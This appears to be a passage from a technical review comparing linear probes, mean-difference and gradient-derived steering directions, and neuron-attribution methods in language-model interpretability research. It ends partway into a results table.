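Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, a probe transferred from one model to the other kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. This percentage was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

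The evidence that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it is suggestive but not strong. When AUROC is near its maximum of 1, a probe can get noticeably worse while losing little AUROC. Measured by how far apart the two classes are, probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and did better than steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

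The control experiments give stronger evidence against treating probes and displacements as interchangeable. When Gemma's mean difference was transferred to LLaMA and Qwen as a displacement, it had 62% to 81% of the steering effect of those models' own mean differences, but when it was transferred as a probe, it had only −13% to 7%. In the reverse case, a probe transferred to Gemma as a displacement kept at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe.

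### What this implies about gradients

None of these measurements used the gradient of the output. They still say something about it, because for a small push the steering effect is approximately

effect ≈ a (g · w)

where g is the gradient of the answer margin, averaged over the test questions and scaled by the activations' length. Take truthfulness in LLaMA. At the same side effect, the direction at λ = τ could take a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mean difference could, but it had only 0.21 times the effect. The output's sensitivity to a unit step along the probe must then have been roughly a seventh of its sensitivity to one along the mean difference. A direction that reads truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.96 was therefore a poor guide to the gradient.

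The mean difference was a better guide, and Sadeghi and Becker tested how much better. They assumed that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, or equivalently that g points along Δμ. Then the relative effect of any direction in the family is its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder the side-effect budget allows it to push. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the predicted relative effects at τ, 10τ and 100τ were 0.38, 0.74 and 0.96, and the measured effects were 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00. Over all six combinations of model and concept, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or more.

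For sentiment in LLaMA, the direction at 100τ steered 1.29 times as strongly as the mean difference, compared with a predicted 1.12 times, so some of the output's sensitivity must lie in other directions. The 14 directions also lie along a single path, so they provide very little information about a gradient with thousands of entries, and a direction far from that path could steer better than any of them.

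Even the exact gradient might not win under the equal-side-effect rule. The gradient is the best direction for a step of fixed length, but the rule fixes the disturbance to neutral text and leaves the length free. For small pushes,

side effect ≈ ½ a² (w · F w)

where F is a matrix that measures how strongly the predictions on neutral text react to a push in each direction. Maximising the effect for a given side effect leads to the direction F⁻¹g. The algebra is the same as for the Fisher discriminant, with the gradient in place of the mean difference and sensitivity on neutral text in place of within-class variance. If g happens to point where neutral text is also very sensitive, another direction will do better.

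A direct test would compute the gradient direction g on the training questions, adjust its strength until it has the same side effect as the mean difference, and compare the two on new questions. It could also measure g's AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker did neither, so their results distinguish between two ways of using labelled activations but don't compare labels with gradients.

Their probes are also computed from formulas rather than trained step by step. With fewer examples than coordinates, logistic regression can settle on a different direction. The *AxBench* result reduces this concern, since its probes were trained and still steered worse than the mean difference. The range of concepts is still narrow, because only truthfulness and sentiment have been measured along the whole family. The truthfulness effect is also a change in the margin between two answers, which may not change the answer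 a model gives.

### Seven directions for correctness

Steering is harder when the probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly, because the probe can succeed by detecting difficult questions, and no change to the activation makes a question easier. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token.

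On logic questions, a probe on the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. The test included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Question difficulty explained much of the probe's success. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts such as the length of the required proof predicted correctness as well as the activations did. But the probe also detected something beyond difficulty. When the model gave one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

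Kirin then tried to raise the model's success rate by steering, with directions from probes trained in earlier work on the model. There were seven ways of choosing what to add:

- the probe's weights
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe's direction, rescaled to the typical size of the activations
- the gradient of a probe's score
- a small trained network (an adapter) derived from a classifier
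- an adapter trained to raise the logit of the correct answer
- an adapter trained by reinforcement learning to produce successful answers

All of them could change what the model wrote, but none consistently changed its success as intended. The gradient of the probe's score did no better than a random direction. Like the gradient in Li and colleagues' remark, it is computed from a probe's output. If the probe is linear and is applied to the activation being steered, the gradient is just the probe's weight vector. It can add new information only when the backward pass runs through later layers, and even then it gives a direction that raises the probe's score.

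The adapter trained on the correct answer's logit comes closer to using the model's output. It raised that logit relative to the alternatives when the model was given the text of a correct answer up to that point. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, the effect on success disappeared. A direction can therefore drive the next token on a fixed prompt without driving the outcome of a long chain of reasoning, and attribution to a single logit would not reveal the difference.

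These tests are too small to show that steering for correctness cannot work. The simplest directions were tried on six tasks each. The reinforcement-learning adapter was tried on 12 tasks with four samples each, and got 23 of the 48 answers right, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering. The steering was also weak, and Kirin acknowledges that it may have been too weak to have an effect.

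A somewhat larger experiment used 90 new questions. Kirin fine-tuned the model to give correct answers when a fixed direction was added and incorrect answers when it was subtracted. Adding the direction after fine-tuning changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0. The fine-tuning itself lowered the model's accuracy by 9.4 points.

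## Pronouns, parties and programming languages: directions computed from the output against trained probes

A network's weights determine how its output depends on each activation, so researchers can calculate a direction from them instead of fitting one to examples. In *Observable Propagation* (2023), Dunefsky and Cohan do this with almost no data, then compare the results with trained directions.

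### From a logit difference to a direction

They call the output to be explained an *observable* and represent it as a vector n with one weight for each token in the vocabulary. For the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", the weight is +1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token. If y is the vector of logits, n · y is this difference.

Suppose the logits were a linear function of an activation x, so that y = Wx. Then

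n · y = n · (Wx) = (Wᵀn) · x

The dot product of the direction Wᵀn with any activation x equals n · y, the observable's value on the resulting output y. This direction is also the gradient of n · y with respect to x, and in a linear model it is the same for every input.

A transformer is not linear, but parts of it become linear if we hold some quantities fixed. The output of an attention head at one token is a weighted sum over that token and the earlier ones:

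output = Σⱼ aⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, the matrix W_OV determines what the head copies from a token, and the attention weight aⱼ determines how much. The attention weights depend on the activations too, but Dunefsky and Cohan treat them as constants. If W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the head's direction is

W_OVᵀ W_Uᵀ n

When one head reads the output of another, the backward calculation multiplies by one more matrix. For a path from head A through head B to the logits, the direction is W_Aᵀ W_Bᵀ W_Uᵀ n, where W_A and W_B are the W_OV matrices of the two heads.

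Dunefsky and Cohan have to approximate an MLP block, so they replace it with a linear function that has the same gradient at one chosen point. To avoid a point where the output has gone flat, they take one input with a very negative observable and one with a very positive observable, and choose a point between them where the observable is zero. LayerNorm, the normalisation before each block, is harmless because it changes the length of the direction but hardly rotates it. For a random observable in GPT-Neo-1.3B, they prove that the expected rotation is less than about 2.5 degrees, and for the three directions in their comparison they measured 2 to 4 degrees.

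The result is a gradient along one chosen path with the attention weights frozen. An ordinary backward pass would sum over all paths and include each activation's effect on the attention weights. Because the direction is fixed, it can score any input, as a probe can.

### Pronouns in GPT-Neo-1.3B

GPT-Neo-1.3B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and its activations have 2,048 coordinates. Dunefsky and Cohan calculated two directions for every head, one for "she" minus "he" and one for "her" minus "him". They expected heads with longer directions to matter more, because a score is proportional to the length of its direction if nothing else is known about the inputs.

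To check this, they used path patching on pairs of prompts with male and female names. Path patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on the other and measures how much the logit difference changes. In the table, 18::11 means head 11 in layer 18.

| Head | Length of direction, she/he | Patching effect, she/he | Length of direction, her/him | Patching effect, her/him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
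| 18::11 | 237.3 | below 0.6 | 157.0 | below 0.4 |
| 17::14 | 236.2 | 5.00 | 159.2 | 2.95 |
| 13::11 | 186.4 | 3.05 | 145.0 | 1.89 |
| 15::13 | 145.4 | 1.20 | 112.3 | 1.86 |

The four heads with the longest directions include the three with the largest patching effects, so the weights alone narrowed 384 heads to a good shortlist. But head 18::11 has the longest direction for "she" minus "he" and little effect. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that its attention may be the reason. The length of the direction measures how strongly the head would affect the pronoun if it attended to a suitable token, but not whether it does, because the attention weights are frozen. The head combines high sensitivity with a small contribution, as did a neuron whose value is zero.

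These directions also give the coupling coefficients mentioned earlier. If y₁ is a head's direction for "she" minus "he" and y₂ its direction for "her" minus "him", the coefficient is

C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / ‖y₁‖²

If activations were spread evenly, those with a score of k on y₁ would have an average score of k × C on y₂. In the million-token test, the predicted and fitted slopes were 0.71 and 0.77 for head 17::14, 0.80 and 0.80 for head 15::13, and 0.75 and 0.76 for head 13::11. All three pairs of directions had cosine similarities above 0.93.

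### Occupations and the cosine of 0.966

Dunefsky and Cohan also studied gender bias. Their occupation observable adds the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracts those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". For prompts such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent", path patching on a single pair of prompts pointed to paths that start at the name and pass through heads 6::6 and 9::1. The occupation direction for these paths had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the pronoun direction for the path 6::6 → 9::1 → 13::11. They conclude that the model uses the same gender feature to choose pronouns and occupations.

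The cosine of 0.966 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both directions come from multiplying by the matrices of the same two heads. A product of such matrices can stretch a few directions much more than the rest, which would turn almost any observable towards them. Each matrix can also pass on at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions, but that alone would not make the two directions similar, since random directions in 128 dimensions usually have a cosine between -0.1 and 0.1. Sending an unrelated observable back along the same path would show how much of the 0.966 comes from the stretching.

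Other evidence supports the conclusion better. Across 600 prompts, the name's activation score along the occupation direction explained 88% of the variance in the model's occupation preference. In ordinary text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly female names such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and the lowest-scoring were words such as "husband", "brother" and "his".

The best evidence comes from an intervention. Dunefsky and Cohan paired each male-name prompt with a female-name prompt and replaced the male name's activation component along the occupation direction with the female name's, the same swap *CausalGym* uses. They also tried doubling the change.

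| Output | Male name | Male name after the swap | Male name after twice the swap | Female name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation preference | −2.95 | −0.55 | 4.88 | 5.01 |
| "She" minus "he" | −5.14 | not reported | 4.88 | 5.04 |

The direction therefore drives both outputs. Steering along it to correct the occupational bias also makes the model write "she" after a man's name.

The plain swap closed 30% of the gap in occupation preference. Under the linear approximation, doubling the swap should have closed 60%, but it closed 98%. The plain swap may fall short partly because the rest of the name's activation still carries information about gender to the output. The doubled swap exceeds the difference that the two names produce, so it may create an activation that no name would.

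### The comparison with trained directions

Dunefsky and Cohan compared their directions with a trained regression on three tasks. Both directions for a task read activations at the same layer.

| Task | Measure | Computed from the weights | Trained regression | Training set for the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" or "he" after a name | r² | 0.945 | 0.945 | 60 prompts |
| "Democrat" or "Republican" after a politician's name | r² | 0.427 | 0.295 | 60 prompts |
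| C or Python code | AUC | 0.9974 | 0.9971 | 50 snippets |

Here r² is the share of the variance in the model's logit difference that a direction's score explains.

The computed direction matches or beats the regression on every task, but this does not show that it is better than a trained direction. The ties for pronouns and code result from the design, because Dunefsky and Cohan report how much training data the regression needed to match the computed direction, which was 60 prompts for pronouns and 50 snippets for code. A regression on 2,048 coordinates has far more weights than 60 training examples, and more data could well have put it ahead.

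The computed directions needed some data too. To find the pronoun path, Dunefsky and Cohan ran the model on a pair of prompts. The directions for parties and programming languages each came from a single head, 15::8 and 16::9, so someone had to pick those heads from the 384 available.

The regressions for the first two tasks, pronouns and parties, may have learned to predict the model's output rather than whether a name is male or a politician is a Democrat, in which case they are not concept probes. Dunefsky and Cohan define the target scores for both tasks as the model's own logit differences, and in their discussion they call the method linear regression, which can be fitted to those scores directly. In their results table, however, they call it logistic regression, which needs two classes. If the discussion is right, both directions were derived from the model's output, one computed from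 its weights and the other fitted to examples.

The party scores also come from different sets of politicians. There were only 80 in total, 40 from each party. The regression was fitted to 60 and scored on the other 20, while the computed direction was scored on all 80. With 20 examples, an r² of 0.295 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.63, which includes 0.427. Even the computed direction left more than half of the variance unexplained.

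The code task instead measures whether a direction separates 730 labelled snippets of C and Python, and the model's output plays no part in the score. The computed direction came from the observable "):" minus "){", because the first line of a function definition usually ends with "):" in Python and "){" in C. This direction, derived from a choice between two tokens, detected the programming language almost perfectly. That is a good result for gradients as detectors, although it depended on someone thinking of a suitable pair of tokens.

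For pronouns, it is hard to tell whether a score tracks the model's output or only detects the gender of the name. The average logit difference is about −5 for male names and +5 for female names, so any score that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with the output.

None of the three tasks tests whether a direction drives the output, because r² and AUC both measure how well a target can be predicted from the activations along that direction. Dunefsky and Cohan steered with a computed direction, but not with the trained ones.

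### Inverting the gradient

*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) compares the causal effects of gradient-derived and trained directions. It uses facts such as "Paris is located in the country of France", which have a subject (Paris), a relation (located in the country of) and an object (France). The aim is to find a direction for "located in France" in the subject's activation.

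They started from earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who approximated the model's computation from subject to object with a linear function:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token and o is the activation at the object. The matrix W is the average *Jacobian*, which contains the gradient of every coordinate of o with respect to every coordinate of s. Chanin and colleagues then run this function backwards:

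v = W† (o − b)

The matrix W† is a pseudo-inverse of W, meaning it undoes W as far as possible. Averaging v over the training prompts for France and scaling the average to length 1 gives a vector called a *linear relational concept*.

Observable propagation multiplies by the transpose of a matrix of gradients, while this method multiplies by an inverse, and the two can give very different directions. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and we want to raise both coordinates of the output by 1. The transpose gives (2, 0.5). The dot product of an input with this vector is a score equal to the sum of the two outputs, and a short step in this direction raises that sum fastest. But a step of (2, 0.5) changes the outputs by 4 and 0.25. The inverse gives (0.5, 2), the displacement that changes each output by exactly 1.

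Inverting W can amplify errors. If W multiplied a third coordinate by 0.01, the inverse would multiply that coordinate, and any error in it, by 100. Chanin and colleagues therefore keep only the 192 directions, out of 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B, in which W has the largest effect. Accuracy was much worse when they kept all of them.

They compared these concepts with a linear support vector machine (SVM), another kind of linear probe, and with the average activation of the subjects that share an object. The facts came from a dataset of 47 relations. To measure detection, they checked whether the highest-scoring direction was the one for the correct object. To measure causal effect, they picked a wrong object at random, such as Germany for Paris, then subtracted the direction for France from the subject's activation at every layer and added the one for Germany. An edit succeeded if the model then gave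 "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

| Direction | LLaMA-2 7B: detection | LLaMA-2 7B: successful edits | GPT-J: detection | GPT-J: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational concept | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Relational concept, using the object's first token at the last layer | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average activation | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

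The relational concepts' advantage over the SVM is more certain for editing than for detection. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data. When every test fact was counted equally, edits with the relational concepts succeeded more often than edits with the SVM in every split for both models, by 10 to 17 percentage points. The relational concepts also detected objects better in every split for LLaMA-2. In GPT-J, the SVM detected objects better in two of the five splits, and the difference in detection was not statistically significant overall.

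The second row of the table fits this pattern. Taking the object from the last layer brings the Jacobian closer to a gradient of the model's actual output. That made detection worse but left the edits about as successful. The choice of layer for the subject also affected detection and editing differently. Edits worked best with directions from earlier layers, while detection kept improving up to layer 19 in LLaMA-2.

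The poor result for average activations does not necessarily contradict the good steering results of the mean difference. Subtracting one average from another gives something close to a mean difference, but Chanin and colleagues first scaled each average to length 1 and report one editing strength per model rather than per method. Averages for different objects share a large common part, which cancels in the subtraction. If two averages had a cosine of 0.9, the edit would be only about a third as long as one made from two perpendicular directions. Some of the difference in success may therefore come from the size of the edit. There was also no limit on side effects.

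The test set also leaves out facts the model got wrong, so the correct object is always the model's answer. The results therefore cannot distinguish detecting the fact from tracking the output.

One finding puzzled Chanin and colleagues. When they calculated W and b from a single prompt, the concept for an object worked much better if the prompt was about a different object. Detection was 69% in that case and 31% if the prompt was about the same object. They suspect that a different object has a regularising effect. The formula offers a more specific explanation. With one prompt, b equals o − W s, so if the same prompt also supplies the object, then

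v = W† (o − b) = W† W s

This is the subject's activation with most of its dimensions removed. The direction for "located in France" would be a reduced copy of the activation for "Paris", with nothing to distinguish France from other countries. If the prompt is instead about Shanghai, v also contains W† applied to the difference between France and China.

### Averaged gradients on 15 tasks

Drechsel and Herbold (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, with 15 tasks and ten models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included pronouns, religions, the countries that cities are in, and copying the right name from earlier in a sentence. They did not train a probe of the usual kind, but they compared the mean difference with a gradient, which Sadeghi and Becker had not done.

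Each example has a factual next word and an alternative, such as "he" and "she" after a passage about Carl. Contrastive activation addition, an established steering technique, fills in each word, records the activation at that word, and averages the differences across examples. A new method leaves the passage unchanged and calculates the gradient of the model's loss for each word with respect to the activation from which the model predicts the next word. It then averages the differences between the two gradients across examples.

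The second calculation is closely related to observable propagation. The loss for a word is the negative logarithm of its probability:

loss("she") = −logit("she") + log Σ exp(logits)

The last term is the same for "he", so it cancels when we subtract:

loss("she") − loss("he") = −(logit("she") − logit("he"))

The averaged gradient is therefore the gradient of the logit difference with its sign reversed. Unlike observable propagation, it includes every path through the model and the effects on attention, and it averages over many inputs instead of relying on one linear approximation.

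To measure each direction's effect on the output, Drechsel and Herbold added or subtracted it and recorded the average change in the probability of the target word. They chose the strength on separate validation data and required that the model's score on ordinary text fall by no more than 1%. The averaged gradient changed the probability about twice as much as the averaged activation did, although both were added to the same activations. A third method averages gradients with respect to the model's weights and changes those weights instead of the activations. It had the largest effect overall, but on tasks that contrast two classes, its difference from the activation gradient was not statistically clear. The averaged activations were best at detection.

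The twofold advantage depends on choosing the layer. Drechsel and Herbold used validation data to choose either a single layer or all layers together for each feature, and they ended up with a single layer 93% of the time. When they used all layers for every feature, the activation gradient lost most of its advantage, while the weight gradients kept theirs.

The two methods also use different token positions, which may matter even more. The gradient comes from the position where the intervention acts, before the model writes "she", while the averaged activation comes from the word "she" itself. A pronoun is easy to detect from its own activation, but a direction that represents "the current word is 'she'" need not make the model write "she" next.

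Drechsel and Herbold examined this problem with sparse autoencoder features, which they could select at either position. Selecting them before the target word raised the average change in probability from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. They conclude that position does not fully explain the gradient's advantage. But they did not run this test on the averaged activations, because the passage before the two words is identical and leaves no difference to average. A fairer comparison would use the mean difference in activations between passages about men and passages about women, taken just before the pronoun. Dunefsky and Cohan's prompts with male and female names would allow this.

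The detection results also need caution, because the gradient method scores an example by comparing the gradient direction with that example's gradient, not its activation. The method's lower detection scores therefore do not show that a gradient direction works poorly for detecting a feature from activations, and they do not conflict with the AUC of 0.9974 for C and Python.

The intervention test measures the probability of the next word, which is almost exactly what the gradient describes. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that this test does not capture effects on longer texts. In *AxBench*, where the model had to write whole responses, the vector trained only to change the output steered worse than the mean difference.

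## Neurons picked by gradient and neurons picked by probe

Most of the directions discussed so far combine hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A researcher can instead look for single MLP neurons, ranked either by how well they predict a concept or by how strongly they affect a target logit. Neurons with high gradient scores might be better features in three ways: each may be easier to describe briefly, fewer of them may account for a behaviour, and changing them may change the output more. These possible advantages have to be tested separately, because a neuron can strongly affect a logit and still respond to a mixture of inputs that is hard to interpret.

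### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe gives some weight to every neuron in a layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained *sparse probes*, which can use only k neurons. When k is 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the concept.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because a layer of 2,048 neurons has more than 700 billion sets of four. Gurnee and colleagues kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the concept. For small k, they used an exact algorithm to find the best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k were left. They then fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the chosen neurons.

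"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used sparse linear probes to look for neurons that represent more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to only one kind of text, such as French or Go code. In the smallest model, setting a single neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so other neurons probably supply much of the same information.

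A sparse probe is badly suited to finding such backups. Once it includes one French neuron, adding a second with the same information doesn't improve its accuracy, so the probe may leave the second out even if later layers use both. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

A high score can also hide a mistake about what a neuron detects. One neuron identified scientific paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score much.

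In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues considered gradient-based methods too slow or too coarse for locating neurons in large models. Newer methods score every neuron with one backward pass per prompt.

### Three scores from one gradient

Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and "Sacramento" when the question mentions San Francisco. The target y is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin", and we take the gradient on the Dallas prompt. Three invented neurons show how much the choice of score matters:

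| Neuron | Gradient | Activation, Dallas | Activation, San Francisco | Gradient × activation (Dallas) | Gradient × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient alone ranks neurons A and B equally. Neuron A contributes to y on the Dallas prompt, so it has the highest gradient times activation, but it doesn't account for the difference between the two answers. Neuron B is inactive on the Dallas prompt, but setting it to its San Francisco value would raise y by about 1.5. Neuron C changes the most between the prompts but has no effect on y.

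A small, preliminary experiment with Gemma-2-2B, posted on a research forum after about 20 hours of work, suggests that neurons like A and C are common. Many neurons in the experiment had a large gradient but hardly changed in activation between the Dallas and San Francisco prompts, while many others changed a lot but had a tiny gradient. Neither kind helped to transfer the answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt.

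For neurons with a large product of the two, copying their changes in layer 19 into the Dallas prompt did reduce the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento", from 6.15 logits to 0.43. The gradient estimate of the shift was 7.70 logits, about 35% more than the actual shift of 5.71.

A commenter objected that this should be unsurprising, because even if the neurons were random, sorting them by their estimated effect would turn up a few with large effects. The commenter is right about the size of the effects, and comparing the top neurons with randomly chosen ones doesn't resolve the objection, because the sorting is designed to produce a large gap. In another test on the same model, patching the 100 top-ranked neurons shifted a logit difference by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen neurons.

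The author replied that the top neurons were also easier to interpret. Their activations had sharper peaks, averaging 7.95 standard deviations compared with 4.13 for all neurons. The sorting could also partly explain the sharper peaks, because the score includes the change in activation between prompts, and neurons with sharp peaks tended to change more.

Such a result is more informative if the researcher chooses the neurons using one set of inputs and tests them on another, and uses the same kind of score to choose both the neurons and the competing features.

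### How RelP changes the backward pass

Arora and colleagues took both precautions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the study of neuron circuits by researchers at Transluce and Stanford University. Their attribution method, RelP, short for relevance patching, is based on an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The model first runs normally. The backward pass then treats several quantities as constants, although they really depend on the activations:

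- the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream
- the attention weights
- part of the nonlinear function inside each MLP neuron

As in ordinary attribution, RelP then multiplies the modified gradient by the difference between the neuron's activation and its activation on a contrasting prompt, or by the activation itself if there is no such prompt.

The normalisation step shows why this can be better than the plain gradient. Normalisation divides a vector by its typical size, so doubling every coordinate leaves the result unchanged. So if we multiply each coordinate of the vector entering the final normalisation by its plain gradient and add up the products, the total is practically zero, however large the logit is. If we hold the divisor constant when computing the gradient, the total equals the logit.

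The neurons themselves need a different correction. In Llama, as in Gemma, a neuron's value v depends on two numbers a and b, each a dot product of the normalised residual stream with its own weights:

v = a × σ(a) × b

If a = 2 and b = 3, then v = 5.28. Multiplying a and b by their plain gradients gives 6.54 for a and 5.28 for b. These add up to 11.8, more than twice v. Holding σ(a) constant reduces the amount for a to 5.28, but the total is still twice v. The *half rule* therefore halves both amounts so that they add up to v.

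These changes keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer. Integrated gradients have a similar property, but Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes to compute them and one for RelP.

Dunefsky and Cohan also treated attention weights as constants, but they followed one path and obtained one direction for all inputs. RelP adds up all the paths and recalculates the scores for every prompt. Both methods miss any effect a neuron has by changing the attention weights of later heads. Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons on the original model with nothing held constant, so an error in the scores makes the selection worse but doesn't distort the test.

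### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The main test used four sentence templates, with openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 sentence pairs per template, called the highest-scoring ones the *circuit*, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron separately at each token.

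To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_model is the average logit difference in the intact model, m_circuit is the difference when only the circuit keeps its real activations, and m_none is the difference when every node has its average value. If these are 4, 3.6 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test replaces only the circuit's activations with their averages. Its score should be close to 0, because a high score would mean the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

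With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. The round figure of 100 neurons in the paper's summary comes from this result. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every token, so the circuit is a tiny fraction of the model. The reverse test also addresses the backup problem in sparse probing, because important backups outside the circuit would have preserved the preference for the correct verb.

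The comparison with sparse autoencoders depended on what counted as a neuron. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of an MLP block's output vector as their neuron baseline, but these have no special status, for the same reason that the residual stream's coordinates have none. When Arora and colleagues used the values inside the block instead, circuits found with integrated gradients became about 100 times smaller, though autoencoder latents (the features in the learned dictionary) still gave somewhat smaller ones. RelP closed this gap, helping neurons considerably, autoencoders trained on MLP outputs only slightly, and autoencoders trained on the residual stream not at all.

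The test was fair to the autoencoders and may have favored them. An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and Arora and colleagues counted the part it missed as a single node in the circuit, even though that part is a whole vector. The commenter's objection is also weaker here, because neurons and latents both benefited from being sorted by estimated effect.

The result also held when Arora and colleagues scored neurons on single sentences instead of sentence pairs, using gradient times activation in place of gradient times difference. Neuron circuits were again smaller than those built from the other units they compared, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

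However, the new sentence pairs came from the same four templates, so the test does not show that these 200 neurons determine the verb in ordinary prose. A circuit with few neurons can also be complicated. Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### Steering the capital of Texas

A second experiment tested whether the selected neurons are interpretable. It used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model can first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a learned dictionary to find features for both steps in another model.

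On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the target, which left 257. They then picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To steer a group, they multiplied all its activations by a single number between −4 and 4.

Suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their descriptions suggested. For example, when the "Texas" neurons were suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Suppressing the "state" group did not change the top answer.

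The choice of target may help explain why a high score did not guarantee a change of answer. Arora and colleagues calculated the scores from the sum of the five highest logits, not from the difference between two answers. A neuron that raises all five logits by the same amount gets a high score but cannot change which of them is highest.

They also steered one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is better evidence than the Texas groups because the neuron had the same role in many questions.

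It is less clear how typical these neurons are. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 by hand because they were easy to describe, so these neurons provide little evidence about the other 234. The researchers also chose the steering strength separately for each group, and the main results don't include a control with the same number of random neurons. As they acknowledge, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

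### How far a gradient can be trusted

A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change in a neuron's activation, but ablation and steering make large changes. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured how large a change can be before this estimate fails. They asked BERT and Llama 2 models factual questions, shifted the activation of one randomly chosen neuron at a time in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer.

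They called a neuron linear if the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 over shifts from −2 to 2. Depending on the model, 88% to 97% of neurons met this standard. The correlation was weaker over larger ranges and when they shifted many neurons together, although it was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5.

These figures probably overstate how reliable gradients are for the neurons researchers care about most. A random neuron in a large model barely affects the answer, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over such a small change. A neuron near the top of a gradient ranking has a larger effect, which can differ more from the gradient's linear estimate. The forum experiment's 35% overestimate is a small piece of evidence for this.

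Zhao and colleagues also compared the ordinary gradient with the measured slope of each neuron's line. The sizes agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the signs often did not. Their method, NeurGrad, reverses the gradient's sign whenever the neuron's activation is negative:

estimated slope = gradient × sign(activation)

On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, NeurGrad's estimate had a correlation of 0.997 with the measured slope, compared with 0.73 for integrated gradients. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.81 for NeurGrad and 0.54 for integrated gradients, and NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds while integrated gradients took 19.

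The correction is puzzling because the gradient of a nearly straight line should already have the right sign. One possible explanation is that a positive "shift" in these experiments moved an activation away from zero, so a negative activation became more negative. The correction would then only convert between two sign conventions. Anyone who adds a fixed amount to an activation should test the sign directly before relying on this formula.

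Zhao and colleagues also used gradients to detect correct answers. For each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question, they estimated every neuron's slope for that answer. Using labelled training questions, they selected neurons whose slope was consistently the largest or the smallest for the correct answer, then let these neurons vote on new questions. Here is the accuracy on four of the tasks, compared with simply taking the model's most probable answer:

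| Task | Llama 2 7B: most probable answer | Llama 2 7B: neuron vote | Llama 2 70B: most probable answer | Llama 2 70B: neuron vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
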